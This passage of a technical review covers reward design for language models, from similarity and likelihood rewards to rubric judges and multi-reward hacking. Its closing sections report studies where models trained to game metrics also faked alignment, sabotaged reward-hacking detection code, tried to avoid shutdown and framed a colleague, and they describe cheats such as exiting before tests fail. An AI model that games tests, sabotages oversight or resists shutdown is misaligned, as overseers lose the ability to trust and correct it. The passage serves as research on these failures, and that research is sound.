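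If a stronger model writes the references, a similarity reward becomes a way for a student to learn from a teacher. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, used gpt-4o-mini as the teacher and two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, as students. With e_s and e_t for the embeddings of the student's and teacher's outputs, the reward is

$$R = \big(\max\{0,\ \cos(e_s, e_t)\}\big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1$$

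A larger α favours near-perfect matches more strongly. The five tasks were short: naming the colour that two others make when mixed, giving an antonym, putting a word in a category, copying a text, and turning a positive sentence negative. Over 100,000 sampled outputs per task, the average similarity reward rose, while a right-or-wrong reward stayed near zero.

This shows that GPT-2 could learn to raise the similarity score, and that partial credit helps when a weak model almost never produces an exact match. But the two curves measure different rewards, so their heights aren't comparable. The study also did not include SFT, although the teacher's outputs would have been ideal SFT data for tasks this simple.

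Plashchinsky concedes that the student cannot systematically outperform the teacher in the embedding space. As with ROUGE, no answer can score higher than the reference. The student will also tend to copy the teacher's errors and biases. SFT on the same outputs has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer imitation. But it does weaken the hope that a student can surpass its teacher by learning from its own samples.

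The paper also warns that generic or templated answers can score well. On the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of the model's outputs fell almost to nothing. Training had apparently converged on one pattern of negative sentence that scored fairly well, so the student no longer produced alternatives that might have scored better.

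### Rewarding the probability of the reference

The trainer can also use a reference to reward the model's reasoning. The model writes some reasoning z, and the trainer then replaces the model's own answer with the reference and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The higher that probability, the higher the reward. This takes only one pass through the network and no separate scorer. The model gains nothing by padding or repeating its answer, because the trainer scores the reference instead.

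Let p_t be the probability of the reference's t-th token, given the prompt, the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens, and let T be the number of tokens. Researchers have turned these probabilities into a reward in several ways:

| Reward | Formula | Tokens at 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Tokens at 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Σ log p_t | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log p_t | −1.69 | −1.15 |
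| Probability | Π p_t | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Mean token probability | (1/T) Σ p_t | 0.537 | 0.550 |

The two sets of token probabilities come from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose the mean, arguing that a product overreacts to small differences such as synonyms. Here one unlikely first word changes the product fivefold but the mean by only 0.013.

That tolerance is a weakness when the unlikely word matters. Suppose the reference is "the drug does not cause sleepiness", and after some reasoning the model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other five words 0.9. If "not" also had a probability of 0.9, the mean would be 0.90 and the probability of the whole sentence 0.53. Instead, the mean is 0.75 and the probability of the whole sentence is 0.006. Like ROUGE, the mean counts "not" as just one word among six.

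RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets without reasoning and sets negative results to zero, so it rewards only reasoning that makes the reference more likely.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, used the full probability in a method called VeriFree. It has the same expected value as the exact-match reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

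If some reasoning leads to the reference 30 per cent of the time, the exact-match reward is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.3. VeriFree's constant reward makes training less noisy.

JEPO, the method in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, starts instead from the SFT objective, the log-probability of the reference. Averaging over the reasoning makes this hard to optimise directly, so Tang and colleagues raise a lower bound on it:

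$$\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The gradient of the bound has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first is a policy gradient that favours reasoning that makes the reference likely. The second is SFT on the reference, with the reasoning added to the prompt. If the model writes no reasoning, only SFT remains. The preferred version of JEPO tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm.

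Zhou and colleagues object to the second part. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to 7 apples when the reference is 6. The log-probability method still trains the model to answer 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the SFT part by the probability of the reference, so bad reasoning contributes little. The concern is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not measure it.

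### Short answers that a program can check

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under the same conditions. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of prompts with long answers.

The table shows the Qwen model's results on the MATH benchmark for greedy answers, which use the most likely token at each step, and for sampled answers. Perplexity is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the reference's tokens, so lower perplexity means the model predicts the reference better.

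| Training | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 222 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | 452 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 429 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 420 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 381 |

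All the rewards worked about equally well with greedy decoding. With sampling, the log-probability reward did 7 to 13 points worse than the right-or-wrong reward across the two models and two maths sets. The logarithm heavily penalises giving the reference almost no chance, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. This improves perplexity but makes a sampled answer more likely to be wrong. Developers who use this reward would therefore do better with greedy decoding.

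The rewards beat SFT by more than 35 points, but SFT taught the model to state the final answer immediately, so the comparison mostly shows that reasoning helps with maths. Tang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using maths problems that came with written solutions. SFT on those solutions improved the model, but generally less than reinforcement learning did. This supports the argument that models benefit from learning on their own reasoning, at least when the final answer gives a reliable signal.

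Other studies compare these rewards with answer checkers. In *RLPR*, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Using the mean token probability as the reward gave an average score of 53.6 across seven benchmarks, against 52.6 for a rule-based checker, 52.0 for a rival system with a trained checking model and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) found that the log-probability reward matched a right-or-wrong reward on maths and science, at 31.5 per cent each, and beat it on general questions by 36.4 to 34.6. These rewards can therefore replace an answer checker for short answers. Neither paper's main comparison includes SFT, so neither shows whether the reward improves on imitation.

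### Long answers that nobody can check

The argument for similarity rewards is mainly about long answers, where the results were much less favourable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the two models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives perplexity on new references, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The counts include about five formatting tokens.

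| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, instructions | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| Average log-probability | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
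| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |

With plain probability as the reward, the models learned nothing about proofs and Llama got worse on instructions, because the probability of a long text is close to zero whatever the reasoning. A reference of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a full probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If better reasoning raises every token to 0.6, the full probability is still only 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the reward hardly changes. The log-probability, however, rises from −139 to −102, which is a clear signal. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, favors log-probabilities for long references for this reason. It also describes NOVER, a method that ranks the sampled reasoning by perplexity to avoid tiny numbers.

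The log-probability reward matched SFT almost exactly because the models stopped writing any real reasoning, and without reasoning the gradient reduces to the imitation term, which is the same as SFT. The developer would have spent extra compute on sampling and ended up with the model that SFT produces without it.

Perplexity is also a limited test because it measures how well a model predicts one particular proof, which is what SFT trains it to do, not whether it can write a correct proof itself. Nobody graded the models' answers, so a difference in quality could have gone unnoticed.

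### Why the reasoning disappeared

At the start of training, the models predicted a long reference better directly after the question than after their own reasoning. Across attempts at the same question, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference. Training therefore rewarded shorter reasoning from the first steps. Reasoning also shortened on maths problems, but there it later lengthened again.

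Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning from collapsing. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both kept it longer, but the models then predicted the references less well. They also started one model with SFT on references placed after generated reasoning, to get it used to having reasoning before the reference. Its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity still only matched that of SFT. They suggest that a model may do enough hidden computation while writing a long answer to make separate reasoning unnecessary, or that long reasoning needs more training before it helps.

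The lower bound may also help explain why the reasoning vanished. *RLP* (2025), which uses a similar reward during pretraining, proves that the two sides of the bound are equal only if the reasoning doesn't affect the probability of the correct text. The log-probability reward therefore penalizes reasoning that helps on some attempts and hurts on others. If the reference gets a probability of 0.9 on half the attempts and 0.1 on the other half, the average probability is 0.5, but the average log-probability is −1.20, the same as for a constant 0.3. A model that skips the reasoning and always gives the reference 0.35 would earn a higher reward, despite being less likely to produce the reference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning also vanished when the reward was the mean token probability, which has no logarithm.

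Tang and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both predicted unseen proofs better with JEPO than with SFT after the same number of passes through the data. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that those runs lasted about ten times as long as their own. JEPO still needed its imitation term, without which the 70-billion-parameter model stopped improving at a worse level. Long reasoning may therefore help eventually, but the evidence is again only about predicting references, and the gain requires far more compute than SFT.

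### When the reward is worth adding

The clearest gains over SFT come from open-ended tasks with many good answers. Embedding rewards did better than SFT on Tibetan headlines and X-ray reports, and they improved instruction-following models already trained with SFT.

For translation, which method works better seems to depend on how good the model already is at the task. SFT was clearly better for Tibetan, which the model barely knew, while a BLEU reward was better for translating English speech into German, where the model started out competent. We would expect this pattern because SFT can train a model on sentences it would never have sampled.

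None of these studies of modern models includes a human comparison of training on the reward with SFT. The only human ratings are for the much older summarisation and translation systems. A developer who has good references should start with SFT, then have people judge whether training on the reward gives better answers than more SFT with the same amount of compute.

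## Can added checks make a cheap reward safe?

SFT and similarity rewards both need reference translations, and many language pairs have hardly any. In March 2026, *Mending the Holes* described a way to train translation models without references. The reward came from MetricX, a learned metric that can rate a translation from −25 to 0 using only the source sentence for comparison. Rating a translation without a reference is called quality estimation.

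MetricX misses serious translation errors. One example asks for a Chinese translation of an English sentence about making gymnastics safe for athletes. MetricX gave scores close to the maximum to three faulty outputs: a Korean translation (−2.36), an English paraphrase (−3.08), and a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes training without worrying about safety (−2.05).

Training on MetricX alone made these errors common. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, wrote in the wrong language 7.67 per cent of the time before training and 92.43 per cent afterwards. A model with only half a billion parameters learned to write every translation twice, which the larger models never did. MetricX can also rate a translation against a reference, which follows the translation in the input, so it treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly.

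The repaired reward, called WALAR, adds two checks:

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language} \\[4pt] r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-1, but here a match is a source word and a translation word that an embedding model links. If the source and translation have 20 words each and 18 of them match, F1 is 0.90. Adding ten invented words to the translation lowers F1 to 0.72, which lowers the reward by 3.6 points.

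The flat −25 is a stronger rule than the language bonus in the Tibetan experiment, where a mixed-language answer could still earn more than a purely Tibetan one. Every translation in the right language scores at least −25, so the model can't make up for the wrong language by doing well on the rest of the reward.

The word check let translations that mixed two languages score well, because a word copied from the source matches itself. The language detector often missed the mixing, so the researchers had to add another detector that finds the foreign segments and masks them.

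They then had Gemini 3 Flash grade translations in 1,414 language directions from 0 to 100. LLaMAX's average rose from 57.25 to 67.03, just above the level the grading instructions describe as good with only minor issues. Outputs in the wrong language got the lowest grade, so the language check accounts for some of the gain. But the average for outputs in the right language also rose, from roughly 62 to 70.

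### Which checks helped?

The researchers also trained LLaMAX with parts of the reward removed. The last two columns cover translation out of a set of representative languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and xCOMET is a learned metric that here gives the lowest score to text in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
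|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check clearly fixed the language problem, but the case for the word check depends on the metric. Without the word check, spBLEU fell below the starting model's score, while xCOMET was slightly higher than with the full reward. The paper says the full reward did best on both metrics, which doesn't match its own xCOMET figures. It also attributes the low spBLEU to translations that say too much. But the starting model's translations were even longer on average (the references averaged 62 tokens), so length can't be the whole explanation.

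The same conflict appeared when the researchers chose the weight of the word check. Raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but lowered xCOMET from 73.58 to 72.53 and worsened MetricX. At 25, all three got worse. They chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more, reasoning that training on one learned metric may inflate others. This is sensible, but spBLEU isn't neutral either, because it rewards translations that match a reference piece by piece, and a check on word-by-word coverage probably encourages those.

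Native speakers compared translations from the trained model and the starting model in two language directions. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42 per cent of cases and the starting model's in 24 per cent, with 34 per cent ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's in 51 per cent and the starting model's in 10 per cent, with 39 per cent ties. The full reward therefore improved translation in these two directions. The speakers did not see translations from a model trained without the word check, so their ratings can't settle the disagreement between spBLEU and xCOMET.

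Like ROUGE, the word check penalises a small error only lightly, even when it reverses the meaning. Omitting only "not" from a translation of "the drug does not cause sleepiness" takes off 1.8 points, and in a 30-word sentence it would take off about 0.3. Only MetricX could penalise the loss of "not" more heavily than the loss of any other word.

### A transparent mix of simple features

In an earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) combined checks that anyone can compute or inspect. They trained 7-billion-parameter models using PPO and measured success with a 34-billion-parameter reward model. Their simplest reward was the number of words divided by 100. They multiplied it by the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, to discourage repetition, and by the similarity between embeddings of the question and the answer, to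 keep the answer on topic.

The full mix kept this product for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it dropped the length term and used embedding similarity to a reference answer.

The first two columns below show how well each reward's ranking of a model's saved versions matched the large reward model's ranking on two datasets. For models trained on the second dataset, the third column gives win rates judged by GPT-4, and the fourth gives ROUGE-L scores on a collection of other language tasks.

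| Reward | Rank correlation, first dataset | Rank correlation, second dataset | Win rate | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length and repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length, repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full mix | 0.99 | 0.97 | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| The large reward model | – | – | 44.0% | 17.3 |

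With length as the only reward, the large reward model's score rose for 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Earlier researchers had found length more effective, but they trained for at most 400 steps.

Multiplying the features worked better than adding them, perhaps because a sum can reward repetition. If a model writes the same 100 words twice, its length score doubles from 1 to 2 and its share of distinct runs falls from 1 to about 0.5. The product stays at about 1, but the sum rises from 2 to about 2.5.

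One measure of success is not enough. Training directly on the large reward model gave the best win rate but halved the score on other tasks (last column), a loss that neither the reward model nor GPT-4's preferences would have revealed. Many of those tasks call for short answers, so longer outputs probably caused some of the loss.

Kim and Seo added features until the reward tracked the large reward model, so the near-perfect correlations are less impressive than they look. They also acknowledge that this model may not represent people accurately. Still, the study shows that with a few simple checks, a reward that fails within a few thousand steps can keep working for at least 5,000.

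### Adding an easy reward to a hard one

Combining rewards can do damage even when each one measures something useful. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one point for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

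| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Credit only for answers both correct and short | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity credit only for correct answers | 0.581 | 175 |

With the summed reward, the model stopped working out the problems and just guessed. A guess always earns the brevity point, while an attempt to solve the problem may earn nothing.

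Li and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model whenever the second reward is easier to get. Suppose correctness and brevity earn one point each. A guess that is always short and is correct 10 per cent of the time averages 1.1 points. A real attempt that is correct 91 per cent of the time and short 10 per cent of the time averages 1.01, so guessing earns the higher reward.

Giving brevity a smaller weight may not solve this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the weight. When no answer in a group solves the problem, the rewards differ only by brevity, so a single short answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 whether brevity is worth half a point or a hundredth. Removing that division, as Dr. GRPO does, did not fix the equal sum, which still ended at 0.212.

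In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced brevity with a deliberately flawed reward that gave a point for any negative final answer. At a 10 per cent weight, this reward did little harm to Qwen3-4B, which reached 0.616. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at the same weight, giving negative answers 99.9 per cent of the time and reaching 0.040. Lower weights only delayed its collapse.

The last row of the table uses a gate. With C for correctness and B for brevity, both 0 or 1, the reward is

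$$r = \frac{C\,(1+B)}{2}$$

A wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1, so brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct. The gate must still give long correct answers some credit, because the model went back to guessing when only short correct answers were rewarded.

Some weighted sums of rewards do work. In *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) combined BLEU, COMET, a reward for varied wording and a length penalty. They added the penalty because early models had raised the variety score by writing longer translations. With a weight of 0.2 on variety, BLEURT, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.586 after SFT to 0.632 for English to Turkish. With a weight of 0.6, BLEURT fell to 0.544 and BLEU fell from 9.04 to 3.34. The study did not include human ratings of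 the translations.

A gate is only as reliable as the reward that controls it. Li and colleagues could compare each final answer with a known solution, but a developer who trains on ROUGE usually has no such test. ROUGE can't replace that test, because it scores the false drug sentence above the correct paraphrase.

*TRACE* (2026) shows the value of a reliable main reward in a different setting. It scored how well a model structured its reasoning on school maths problems. When trained on this score alone, the model cut its reasoning to one claim with minimal evidence. Adding a length reward led it to write well-structured reasoning that had little to do with the facts. Also rewarding correct answers reduced both problems.

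### Rubrics

A rubric is a long list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. They compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three stronger models to check the judges' decisions.

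Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply but the panel's score soon levelled off. The judge's most common error was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical prompts.

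Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, were consistent with the panel's. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

But a better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it wasn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

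The rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 per cent to errors or content it should avoid, so they had much the same weakness as ROUGE recall. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew longer and contained more false claims as training went on, but they note that this doesn't prove the imbalance was the cause. They trained only once per setting.

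One proposed remedy is to keep changing the checks, which slowed a model's decline in one study but didn't prevent it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random set of criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn credit every time. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics lost 21.5 points from its peak, as graded by a stronger judge. Dropping about 30 per cent of the criteria reduced the loss to 18.0 points, and dropping half reduced it to 16.4. The peaks with dropout were only about two points higher.

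### What counts as an independent measure

These repairs mostly fixed the failure they were designed for and left others in place. The critics that Wang and colleagues trained showed the same pattern, first writing too many criticisms and then repeating one. A rising reward can't show that a repair worked, because a new exploit would raise it too, so developers need a measure that wasn't used in training.

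Yang and colleagues graded their models every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell. That fall is a better warning than the gap between the scores, because a constant difference in strictness could explain the gap but not why one score fell while the other rose. The fall could still mislead if the stronger judge's errors changed as the model's answers did.

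Two different metrics may not be independent. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used several metrics to select translations, each time from 20 candidates, then scored the selected translations with all of the metrics. The table shows English-to-Chinese results.

| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most likely word at each step) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
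| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

Each learned metric gave higher scores to the translations it had been used to select. When Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations, they found that COMET scores rose by almost two points even where selecting by COMET left chrF, a measure of character overlap, unchanged. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, probably because BLEURT and COMET were trained on similar data, but the effect was smaller. COMET scores were also inflated relative to human ratings. Language-model judges had the same bias towards their own selections.

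These experiments covered selection and filtering training data, where the distortion was weaker, but not reinforcement learning. They still give good reason to doubt a gain that appears only on a metric closely related to the one used in training.

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU fell rapidly when they rewarded translations only for scores from the COMET family. They attribute the fall to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they added BLEU to the reward, both scores rose. But their main measure of quality averages BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. The first two were in the reward and the third is closely related to COMET, so the average can't show whether the model had found a flaw that the metrics share.

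A check that is independent of the judge can also share the rubric's flaws. HealthBench used different prompts and criteria written by doctors, and it exposed the errors of GPT-4o-mini. It missed the harm from the rubrics themselves because 76 per cent of its own weight also rewards things an answer contains. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench even though the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the starting model.

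Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In every run, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end. The method can help decide when to stop, but it also can't detect a bad rubric, because it only measures how fully the model has learned the rubric it was given.

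A measure also becomes less independent when developers use it to choose the checks. Kim and Seo used their large reward model to guide their choice of features, though it never supplied the reward for their mixes. The WALAR experiments used spBLEU to set the weight of the word check and help select the training data, and used MetricX and the language detector in both training and evaluation. The best evidence that translation improved is therefore Gemini's grades and the native speakers' choices.

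## Does gaming a cheap score spread to other behaviour?

The failures described so far are all in the text a model writes to raise its score. A reader can see that a summary ends in "And" or that a translation is a hotel review, and a doctor would notice that the drug sentence is false. Training might also do less visible harm. A model rewarded for gaming one score could learn a general habit of optimizing for whatever measure is applied to it, and that habit might appear in tasks unrelated to BLEU or ROUGE.

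Training on one task can affect another because both use the same parameters. Suppose an update with step size η and coefficient c makes answer y to prompt x more likely. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a different answer y′ to a different prompt x′ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, c\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

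The dot product is positive when the same change in the parameters makes both answers more likely. If a network uses some of the same internal features to cheat on a test and to deceive a user, rewarding the cheating could make the deception more likely. If training on BLEU only strengthens a preference for certain phrases, it may have no effect on honesty. We can't tell from the formula which of these happens in a real model.

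### Models taught to game text metrics

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless gaming spreads to other behaviour. They collected over a thousand prompts for short pieces of writing or code, each including the grading method, and paired each prompt with an answer that exploits that method. They then trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on these answers with SFT.

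Many of the gamed measures were text metrics. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) reused the dataset in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* and looked for exploits including stuffing an answer with keywords, repeating text word for word, and cutting substance to suit a readability formula or word count. They also looked for flattery of the grader and code that works only on the listed tests. Models also raise overlap scores through padding and repetition, so this dataset is closer to similarity rewards than most research on reward hacking.

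After training, the models gamed new tasks too. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment, and not every model showed it to the same extent.

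Taylor and colleagues also trained control models on the dataset's honest answers to each prompt. The controls did not become misaligned in the same way, so the misalignment must have come from the gamed answers rather than from fine-tuning on prompts that mention grading.

However, these models learned from finished examples of cheating. A model in reinforcement learning has to find exploits in its own samples, and many may never appear there. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary for this reason. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the tasks as "toyish and unrealistic".

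Meek and colleagues found some evidence that gaming a text metric and cheating on a coding test have a common basis inside the network. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations as it worked on coding problems with faulty tests, and found a direction by comparing the activations for sentences in which it planned a cheat with those for sentences in which it declined to. When they steered the model away from this direction, it cheated less on code and gamed the metrics much less often in 309 writing tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*.

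Meek and colleagues then steered the same model while it wrote short stories in which a character has to answer an awkward question. Pushing the activations towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and pushing them the other way made the characters lie less often, though this effect was smaller. This only hints at a link with dishonesty, because the model was writing a character's lies, not lying to a user. For the writing tasks, the researchers also had to tune the steering strength on 91 separate examples, and the most effective vector was one they had tailored to those tasks.

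### Cheats learned in coding environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied cheating learned through reinforcement learning. They first told a pretrained model about some cheats, either in documents it was trained on or in the prompt. One cheat ends the program before any test can fail, so the grader records a success. They then trained the model on coding environments, taken from Anthropic's real training runs, in which these cheats worked.

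Other kinds of misbehaviour increased at about the same time as the model learned to cheat. Half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, it seemed well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

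The researchers prevented most of the spread by adding a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, gave the model hints about two cheats, and trained it with GRPO for 24 steps. Misalignment increased only in runs where the model learned to cheat. In one test of misalignment, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Adding a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" did not stop the cheating but kept misalignment close to the level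 of models that never cheated.

These results matter for similarity rewards because the model earned its reward through the same kind of cheating with and without the added line, so whether cheating spreads to other behaviour seems to depend on what the model associates with it. If the model has learned from its training text that cheating goes with deceit and sabotage, rewarding cheating may make it more prone to those too.

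Jose and Stastny tested this idea by teaching a model to associate reward hacking with a new trait. They trained it on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When the model then learned to cheat on code, it based many more of its answers to ethical questions on consequences. Learning to cheat without the documents did not cause this increase.

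Removing an existing association was much harder. Jose and Stastny trained another version on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged in a debate, but these stated opinions were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher than those of models not trained on the documents, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36.

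### How reliably does it spread?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking "highly generalizable", which fits some experiments but is too strong as a general rule. Some open models have learned to cheat often on coding tests but shown almost no misbehaviour outside tasks where they could raise a score. Jose and Stastny also note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

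The evidence is better for the narrower claim that cheating on one task leads to cheating on similar ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking learned in a small test environment carried over to unseen domains. This can depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on one set of exploits in coding problems and tested on exploits they had not seen. Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when explicitly told to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so without being told.

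Cheating can also spread between models when no training takes place. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94 per cent of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 per cent of agents that had seen only honest work.

### Would training on BLEU have the same effect?

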